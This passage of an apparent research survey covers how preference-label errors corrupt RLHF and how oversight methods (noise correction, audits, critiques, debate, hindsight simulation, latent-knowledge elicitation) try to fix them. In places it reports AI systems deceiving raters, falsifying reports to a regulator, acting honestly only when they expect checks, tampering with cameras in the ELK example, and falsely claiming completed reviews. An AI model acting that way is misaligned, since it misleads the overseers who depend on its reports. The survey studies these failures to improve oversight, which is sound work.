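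They argue that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended work by language-model agents, where nobody can list the possible histories in advance. They train a second AI system to read the agent's full record and point out deception, instead of modeling the evaluator's beliefs. A verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward when the evidence supports it. In tests with small language models, this reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26% more than the strongest alternative. The approach doesn't require knowing B, but it does require a full record and a verifier that is usually right.

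*RLHS* (2025) addresses the related problem that a user may see everything in a conversation and still misjudge how its advice will turn out later. Lang and colleagues' belief model rules out this mistake for a rater with a full view, because it counts only what happens during the task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines how beliefs about the grader affect behavior in early and late versions of a model in OpenAI's o3 line during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Changing its beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's behavior but a large effect on the late version's. This experiment doesn't test the deceptive inflation theorem, which doesn't require an agent to think about raters. But an agent that does respond to its beliefs about the grader might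 behave honestly only where it expects someone to check, and labels from those situations would then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

The timed experiments by Wen and colleagues are closer to the theory because raters accepted more wrong answers after training, but they were not designed to measure B. A direct test could show people logs with blanks, ask how likely they think a hidden failure is, and see whether their answers predict which logs they choose. Researchers could then train an agent on those choices and check whether it starts hiding errors when raters' suspicion is below the level the formula predicts.

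## Random error, shared bias and what correction recovers

Belief-aware training requires developers to know what raters believed, which they rarely do. Most methods for repairing preference labels assume only that raters sometimes record the wrong choice, and try to estimate how often. This works well for random error, but to correct shared bias, developers usually also need some labels from people who saw the full outputs.

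### What random flips cost

In the simplest model, raters reverse each gold label with the same probability, ε, whatever the two outputs are. If gold labels favor A in a share p of comparisons, the recorded labels favor A in a share

P = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one-half from both sides gives

P − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Flips therefore shrink every preference toward 50% by the factor 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.2, a true preference of 70% looks like 62%. The better system still wins as long as ε is below 0.5, and a developer who knows ε can recover the true share:

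p = (P − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7

Random error mainly increases the number of labels a project needs. At ε = 0.2, the lead to be detected in the labels is only 0.6 times as large. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of labels, the project needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8, times as many. The multiplier is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.05 because half of random answers are right by chance.

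The correction can backfire when errors depend on the outputs. Suppose A is always the blurred output, and raters reverse 40% of the gold labels that favor A but only 10% of those that favor B. If gold labels favor A 60% of the time, the recorded labels favor A just 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). Raters are wrong in 28% of comparisons overall. A developer who puts ε = 0.28 into the formula gets 27%, which is even further from the truth than the uncorrected labels. The right formula uses both error rates, a for labels that should favor A and b for labels that should favor B:

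p = (P − b)/(1 − a − b) = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6

To use it, the developer has to know the two rates separately, and the recorded labels don't reveal them.

### Nine votes

Many projects collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. In the earlier example where blur doubled the noise on both outputs, one rater picked the better output 64% of the time, and the majority of nine independent raters would pick it about 81% of the time. That 81% is too high if the raters all see the same degraded copy, because they share its external noise. In the example where raters discounted a single blurred output, each rater picked the better output only 24% of the time, and the majority of nine would pick it about 4% of the time.

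A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item.

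Ignoring the correlation can make a weak result look conclusive. On one type of task, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons and tested whether one set of answers was better. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each comparison once did so in 52%. On two other types of task, the tests almost always agreed.

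The number of effective votes measures precision, not accuracy. In the same study, three leading models from different companies made mistakes less often than ten weaker judges but were more likely to make the same ones. The three models were worth only 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time on a set of 400 comparisons. The ten weaker judges were worth 3.8 votes, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as errors.

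These figures describe AI judges, and human raters have different weaknesses. However, the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues also agreed with one another much more than they would have if their errors were independent.

### Inconsistent raters

Two 2026 papers examine whether human preference data contains errors that averaging won't remove. One analyzes existing ratings, and the other proposes a cause and a way to look for it.

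For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings along with PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases, and one person gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a robustness check in their appendix, where the rate was 55% across 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

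In PluriHarms, 36% of ratings of similar requests differed by at least 15 points. But the ratings covered only seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect a harm rating. In the other three, which asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then scored each rater's inconsistency by dividing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, by how much randomly chosen ratings of theirs varied. The more consistent half of raters judged requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were just random error, the two halves should have had about the same average.

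The paper reports that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. But in the appendix's simulations, with five raters per request, the verdict changed for 17 of 150 requests when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. The first count is 11.3% of requests and the two together are 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the effects of removing the less consistent raters and removing the more consistent ones.

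It's also unclear whether filtering improved the verdicts. There were no gold labels to check them against, and the inconsistency score compares ratings of different requests on the same theme. A theme can include both mild and dangerous requests, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything about privacy as harmful may look consistent. That could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. The results are good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but weak evidence about which raters to trust.

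Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which they estimate would add about 5% to the cost of labeling. They also suggest giving less weight to inconsistent raters, but leave open whether this would improve a reward model. Neither dataset varied how much raters could see, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a partial view.

### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing or exhausting work could change what raters prefer. For example, people who have spent hours reading about abuse might favor answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of labels come from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing A by δ, the share of labels favoring A shifts by

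fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points, whether the project collects a thousand labels or a million.

Correlation between raters makes such a shift harder to detect. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. Their labels then provide as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The standard error of the average rises from about 1.6 points to 7.2, so a 3-point shift would be indistinguishable from random error.

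These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure strain, its effect on labels or the correlation between raters. They propose testing AI systems with 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others purely factual, to see whether the systems are unusually validating only on the distressing topics. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one model from different stages of training. They acknowledge that the pilot could show whether their measurements work, but not whether strained raters caused a difference. Testing that would require records of raters' work or an experiment that varies their conditions.

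### Estimating each rater's error rates

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for combining labels from raters of different quality in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method as alternating between two steps. It uses the estimated error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It usually starts from the majority vote and repeats the steps until the estimates barely change.

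Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the first rater's choice gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of A, and each of the other two choices divides those odds by 1.5. The result is 8.4 to 1, or an 89% probability that A is the right choice, although A lost the vote.

The Dawid–Skene method can also handle raters who make one kind of error more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation where raters missed items that belonged in a category more often than they wrongly included others. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the right answers, while majority vote and a vote that weighted each rater by a single reliability score both recovered 79.4%. For preference labels,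 the two possible answers could be "the blurred output is better" and "the clear output is better", which would let the method account for raters who wrongly favor clear outputs.

However, Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer. It also can't distinguish raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong in the same way, because reversing every right answer would fit the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most raters are right. If every pair in a project were like the 24% case above, the method would estimate the raters' accuracy at 76%. After a typical vote of seven to two, it would assign a 99.7% probability to the wrong answer.

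GLAD extends Dawid–Skene by also estimating how difficult each item is. A rater is right with probability σ(αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A negative β would describe a pair that misleads able raters, but the votes on that pair would look exactly like votes on an easy pair with the opposite answer, so this addition doesn't solve the problem either.

Other methods try to model the correlation directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for how strongly each pair of AI judges tends to agree. In its worked example, two of three judges share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it has each judge's exact error rates, because it counts the two similar votes as separate evidence.

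Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method of this kind can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. They also show when further checks can't help. Suppose a label says the robot hand grasped the ball, and reviewers who watch the same video approve the label 90% of the time whether or not the hand did. Ten approvals then leave the odds that the label is right unchanged. If a video from another angle led reviewers to approve 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, a single approval from that angle would raise the label's chance of being right from 50% to 90%.

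More elaborate methods may also gain little in practice. Hossain and colleagues built a system that used 100 trusted labels to choose between majority voting and methods that allow for shared errors. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose majority voting every time.

### Correcting the training loss

Developers often have only one label per pair, so they can't compare raters. They can instead change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Several recent methods do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't train a separate reward model.

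*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one of these methods, robust DPO (rDPO). If L is the loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. Over many labels, the effects of the flipped ones cancel out, and the average is the loss that correct labels would have given. This works only if ε is correct and the flips don't depend on the outputs. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

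A simpler variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), gives every label a probability ε of being wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes a method that decides how to treat each label during training. If the partly trained system strongly favors the answer the label marks as worse, the method treats the label mainly as flipped. If the system barely favors either answer, the method treats the pair mainly as a tie.

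Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these methods with their own, RW-DPO. They trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping some labels at random. An AI reward model then judged its answers against those of a model trained with standard DPO on the original labels. The table shows how often the model trained on flipped labels won, so 50% means the two were judged equally good.

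| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered only part of the loss, even though it had the true flip rate. Its correction is right on average, but it can't restore the precision that flips remove. By the earlier formula, when 30% of labels are flipped, each label is worth about a sixth of a correct one.

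PLC-DPO and RW-DPO seem to remove the damage completely, but repairing flipped labels can't be the only reason. Both methods also beat standard DPO when the researchers flipped nothing, perhaps because the original labels contained errors or because gentler training suits this model. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO was better at identifying flipped labels, but it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11–13% of the others.

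### Weighting labels by confidence

RW-DPO gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. Every label starts at 1, and the method lowers the weight only if the partly trained system's own ranking clearly contradicts the label.

This assumes that the system is already mostly right. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can spot flips from one label per pair. Even if a method knew the true difference in score between two outputs, d, and flipped and correct labels were equally common, it would misclassify at least this share of labels:

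1/(1 + e^|d|)

The share is 27% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 3. The method can therefore find errors on easy pairs, such as careless clicks, much more reliably than errors on close pairs.

Shared bias is even harder to correct, because the system may learn the bias and then disagree with the correct labels. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which the method had to learn which features raters truly cared about. With correct labels, the learned preference was about 9 degrees off the true direction. When labels were flipped at random, the error rose to about 22 degrees for both standard DPO and RW-DPO. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, the error was 34 degrees for standard DPO and 32 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO did slightly better than the alternatives, but it left most of the error caused by the biased flips.

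Weights can also come from the raters' own confidence. If labels at some confidence level are right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the best weight for each label is ln[a/(1 − a)]. For the hypothetical rater Omar, who was right 90% of the time at his higher confidence level and 50% at his lower one, the weights would be 2.2 and 0.

A project has to estimate *a* from gold labels. It may need a separate estimate for each kind of view, since a partial view can raise confidence, as it did in the school-merger experiment.

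### Error rates that depend on the view

If blur, missing sources or haste cause errors, a method should expect more errors where the view was worse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, developed a version of DPO that allows this. It gives each pair its own flip probability:

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω₁h₁ + ω₂h₂ + …)

Each h is a feature of the pair, and training estimates the ω values. Xu and colleagues used the answers' length, how well the model predicted their text, and how far apart the model scored them. A project with partial-view labels could add the video's resolution, the number of missing sources or the time the rater spent.

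When the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, this method did much better than methods that assume a single flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with it identified the better answer in 78.9% of test pairs, compared with 66.6% for the next-best method and 65.0% for standard DPO.

The test suited the method, though. The researchers created the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to correct them, but they gave it only the features related to length. They prove that with unlimited data, the method recovers the right preferences if its estimated flip probabilities are accurate. This condition is hard to meet because labels alone are often not enough to distinguish an error from a preference. Suppose raters choose the blurred clip in 30% of comparisons. This could happen if gold labels also favored it 30% of the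 time and raters were always right, or if gold labels favored it 90% of the time and raters reversed three-quarters of all the labels.

### A full-view audit

A project can measure these errors by rechecking a random sample of pairs with the full outputs visible. Suppose a project has 10,000 partial-view labels comparing systems A and B, and 60% favor A. The sampling error is about ±1 point, so A looks like the clear winner.

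The project then picks 400 of the pairs at random. Careful judges relabel them without seeing the original labels, and they have the complete outputs, the sources and enough time. The label changes from A to B in 56 pairs and from B to A in 24, so 20% of the labels change and A's share falls by 8 percentage points.

The corrected estimate applies this drop to all the labels:

60% − 8% = 52%

Its margin of error depends mainly on the audit. If c is the share of labels that change, s is the net shift, n is the number of audited pairs, N is the number of original labels and P is the share of them that favor A, the 95% margin is approximately

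1.96 × √[(c − s²)/n + P(1 − P)/N]

The margin comes to ±4.4 points. A could be slightly better or slightly worse than B, so the project no longer has good evidence of a winner. Collecting a million more partial-view labels would reduce the margin only to ±4.3. Reducing it to ±2 would take about 2,400 audited pairs.

The project could also discard the original labels and use only the 400 new ones, which would give the same 52% with a margin of ±4.9 percentage points. Here, the 10,000 original labels add about as much precision as 90 more audited pairs would. They add much more when fewer of them are wrong. The table assumes 400 audited pairs and keeps the same ratio of changes in the two directions.

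| Labels that change | Corrected share for A | Margin with all labels | Margin from the audit alone | Audited pairs needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | ±6.1 | ±4.9 | 260 |
| 20% | 52% | ±4.4 | ±4.9 | 490 |
| 10% | 56% | ±3.2 | ±4.9 | 910 |
| 5% | 58% | ±2.4 | ±4.8 | 1,650 |

When 40% of labels change, correcting the original labels gives a less precise answer than ignoring them. The two methods are equally precise when about 25% change. A statistician can avoid this loss of precision by giving the original labels partial weight, which falls toward zero as the labels become less informative.

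Unlike Dawid–Skene, the audit doesn't require raters' errors to be independent. It does require a random sample, because rechecking only suspicious pairs will overestimate the error rate. It also requires judges who can give gold labels. Judges who can't recognize a flaw in a proof even with a full view will repeat the original raters' mistake.

Some labels would change even if the second judges had the same partial view, since people often disagree on close pairs. A project can measure this by having new raters label another random sample under the original conditions. If 12% of those labels change, about equally in each direction, then ordinary disagreement probably changed a similar share of the labels in the audit. Those changes would mostly cancel out, so they wouldn't explain the 8-point drop.

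An audit of this size is better suited to ranking systems than to training them, because it corrects an average, and training a reward model requires knowing which kinds of output raters overrate. Dividing the 400 pairs evenly into eight kinds leaves 50 of each, with a margin of about ±12 points on each correction. Training also changes the outputs. Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained, so error rates from an audit of early outputs could be too low for later ones.

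### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many full-view labels to buy. If a full-view label costs ten times as much as a partial-view one, a budget that buys 1,000 partial-view labels would buy 100 full-view ones.

If the only problem is that raters flip 20% of labels at random, 1,000 partial-view labels contain as much information as 360 correct ones, so they are a better purchase than 100 full-view labels. If the partial view instead shifts A's share by 8 points, the 1,000 partial-view labels have a typical error of about 8.2 points, almost all of it bias, while the 100 full-view labels have no bias and a typical error of 5 points. At very small budgets, partial-view labels are more accurate even with this bias, because the few full-view labels the budget covers are too noisy. The two options are about equal when the budget covers 35 full-view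 labels or 350 partial-view ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern in training experiments. Their cheap labels, which cost a tenth as much as good ones, came from a small AI model that often made mistakes. Their good labels were the known answers to questions about everyday situations. They trained a larger model on cheap labels, then on good ones, and varied the split. The table shows the best result for each budget, measured in the number of good labels it could buy.

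| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At the middle budget of 257, nine-tenths of the labels were cheap, but about half of the money went to good ones. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and training on the good labels then corrected some of what it had learned. Using the good labels for the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at this budget, but made no difference at the other budgets. Mixing the two kinds of label helped less when the cheap ones came from a better model.

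Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, probably because it already had most of the knowledge it needed and only had to learn the task. Today's systems are far more capable, so a few careful labels might help a lot when a system already has the relevant knowledge. But a small AI model's mistakes may not resemble the biases people share when they see degraded or incomplete outputs. A system trained on human labels could also learn to predict what raters will approve of, and a few good labels might not correct this.

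A project can also decide how to handle each pair separately. Yang and colleagues' system can accept a label, ask for another check, ask for a new label or send the pair to an expert. It tracks how likely the label is to be right and how likely a shared bias is to be supporting it. In a fact-checking test that used AI judges, it made no errors and cost 17% less than a version that planned only one step ahead. Tracking the label and the bias together rather than separately saved only about 3%. The system also needs advance estimates of how often each kind of check approves a wrong label, which a project could get from a full-view audit.

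## Helping raters see more: critiques, debate and delayed judgment

Few people could check labels for a long program or an unfamiliar scientific claim without help. Most of the help researchers have tested comes from other AI systems, which point out flaws, argue about the answer or simulate what happens when someone acts on it.

### Critiques that point to flaws

A critique is a short comment that identifies a problem, such as a fact missing from a summary. A rater who reads it knows where to look, and checking a reported flaw usually takes less time and skill than finding it.

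In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to critique summaries. Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary and scored it from 1 to 7. Some also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. For part of the test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found it 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The writers of those summaries judged 73% of unassisted raters' comments valid and 71% of assisted raters' comments valid, so raters weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. The critiques also lowered the average score of AI-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9.

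The benefit is less certain for preference labels. In an earlier experiment, the same team gave critiques to people who were choosing between answers, and treated the majority choice of five people without help as correct. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the smaller improvement from AI-written ones could have been due to chance. Using the majority choice as the standard may hide some of the benefit, because raters can be marked wrong for noticing a flaw that most of the five missed.

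OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and recorded what they had done. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the model to write the kind they preferred. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded convincing.

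CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although these contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique and could add or delete comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They made fewer false reports than CriticGPT, but more than contractors working without help. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

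The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so the gap doesn't measure how much a critique improves a rater's judgment of a typical answer.

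A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the list, but they didn't know which length would produce the best labels. Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms (60.0% versus 48.2%), but its individual criticisms were less often correct.

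### Evidence without a verdict

False criticisms do less damage if raters check them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers tested the effect of the form of help on this in a fact-checking task. Raters decided whether sentences from an AI system's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

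The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of help on the 280 difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that raters were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that suggested an answer made them less accurate.

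In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed earlier, more optimistic research on simple forms of oversight. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, which is another reason for caution. They recommend testing whether a method beats simply accepting the AI's answer. The fact-checking system does, but people judged only 15% of the sentences.

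### Debate about a hidden source

In a debate, two advisers who can see the relevant material argue for opposing answers, and a judge who can't see it picks one. The judge learns about the hidden material from the passages the advisers quote. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Both debaters wrote an opening statement, and then the judge could ask questions, request another round or end the debate. The software highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were real. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average but chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies.

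The researchers also examined the wrong decisions. In 52% of the wrong decisions from consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. But in 46% of the wrong decisions from debates, the debater defending the right answer failed to use important evidence that a better debater might have used.

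The table compares this study with three later findings. In the first two rows, the unaided figure is an estimate because the judges gave initial odds, which were nearly always close to even. In the last two rows, it is the judges' accuracy before they got help, with the consultancy group first and the debate group second.

| Study | Advisers | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
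| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| The same | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

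Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story, and debate brought judges' accuracy close to the 89% or more that the researchers expected from people who could read the story. Letting judges ask questions made no difference, so a project could prepare debates in advance. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. With an AI judge, this raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Ordinary RLHF resembles consultancy in this respect, because it also selects for persuasiveness and has no opponent.

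These results depend heavily on verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Short debates may also help too little. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that arguments made judges slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

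People had no opinions about the stories, but they often do about real questions. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or skeptical views of the disease. When a single adviser argued against a judge's incorrect answer, the judge ended up right 75% of the time, but judges whose correct answers were challenged still ended up wrong 51% of the time. Debate improved accuracy by 7 points, which fits the school-merger experiment, where people's choices returned to the control group's level once they had read both sides.

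The newest result, a 16-point gain in accuracy, is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known technologies and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief, which helps explain why initial accuracy was so low. The reported percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. The 95% margin on the final figure is about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The experiment also had no hidden source with verified quotations, which may be why debate helped these judges less than it helped those in the story experiments. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

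None of these experiments trained a system on the judges' decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer by using debate to help a weaker AI judge label a stronger model's answers for training. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four became less successful as the supervised system got stronger.

### Judging after the outcome

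For advice that raters can't judge until someone acts on it, *RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the rater before asking for a preference. The main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products when the shopper can't. The procedure has four steps:

1. The shopper asks about the products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A second AI system simulates what happens next, such as the buyer discovering that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
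3. A rater compares two of these interactions with the outcomes visible.
4. Training uses the resulting preference labels in the usual way.

The simulation leaves out the chatbot's claims about the product. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but a false claim can't make the simulated television better. Exaggeration therefore earns much less reward, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

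The researchers tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase met their requirements. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

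| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Raters barely distinguished the two chatbots in their immediate ratings, although one left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that hindsight can help raters see a difference they would otherwise miss.

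It is weaker evidence about human preference labels, because an AI judge provided the training ratings. The researchers also knew every product's features, so they could check each outcome. A simulation of how a new medicine affects people over ten years would be much harder to trust. Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem, but it is slow and may expose people to harm.

Hindsight can also be one-sided. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot wrongly talked a shopper out of a good purchase, the shopper would never find out, so relying on such ratings could reward excessive caution.

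### Asking the system what happened

The AI system being judged may have more information about its work than any critic or simulation. A rater watching the robot hand could ask the system whether it really grasped the ball. But it would be hard to know whether to believe the answer, since the agents Smyth and colleagues tested often falsely claimed to have done a full review.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine when it wasn't. The system's predictions might depend on the tampering even though nothing in the video reveals it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train such a system to report what it knows about events off-screen.

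If people train a system by asking questions they can answer and rewarding correct replies, it could learn either to report the information it has or to predict what the questioner believes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if the questioner makes no mistakes in training, both strategies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor honesty.

Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label the answers to 1,000 questions, and a misleading camera angle makes them get 20 wrong. An honest system matches 980 labels, while one that perfectly predicts what people believe matches all 1,000. Training therefore favors the second system, which will say that the hand grasped the ball whenever the video looks that way, even if it didn't.

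A second camera could catch some of these false answers. But if raters use footage from both cameras to label the training data, the system can learn to predict what people believe after watching both. ARC, the research group that published the original report, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

Critiques have a milder version of the problem. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognize a poor summary with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. The results suggest that even the largest models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. So when a critique mentions no serious flaw, a rater can't conclude that the model detected none.

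### Which limits each method eases

The right kind of help depends on what prevents the rater from giving the gold label.

| Method | Information it can expose | Main limit it eases | Who selects the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Overlooked flaws | Lack of time or skill | The critic |
| Search results and quotations | Outside facts | Missing evidence | The search system |
| Debate | Passages from a hidden source | Missing evidence, lack of time | Two opposing advisers |
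| Hindsight | Consequences | Missing evidence, lack of skill | The simulation, or events |
| Asking the system | Anything the system knows | All four, if the answer is honest | The system being judged |

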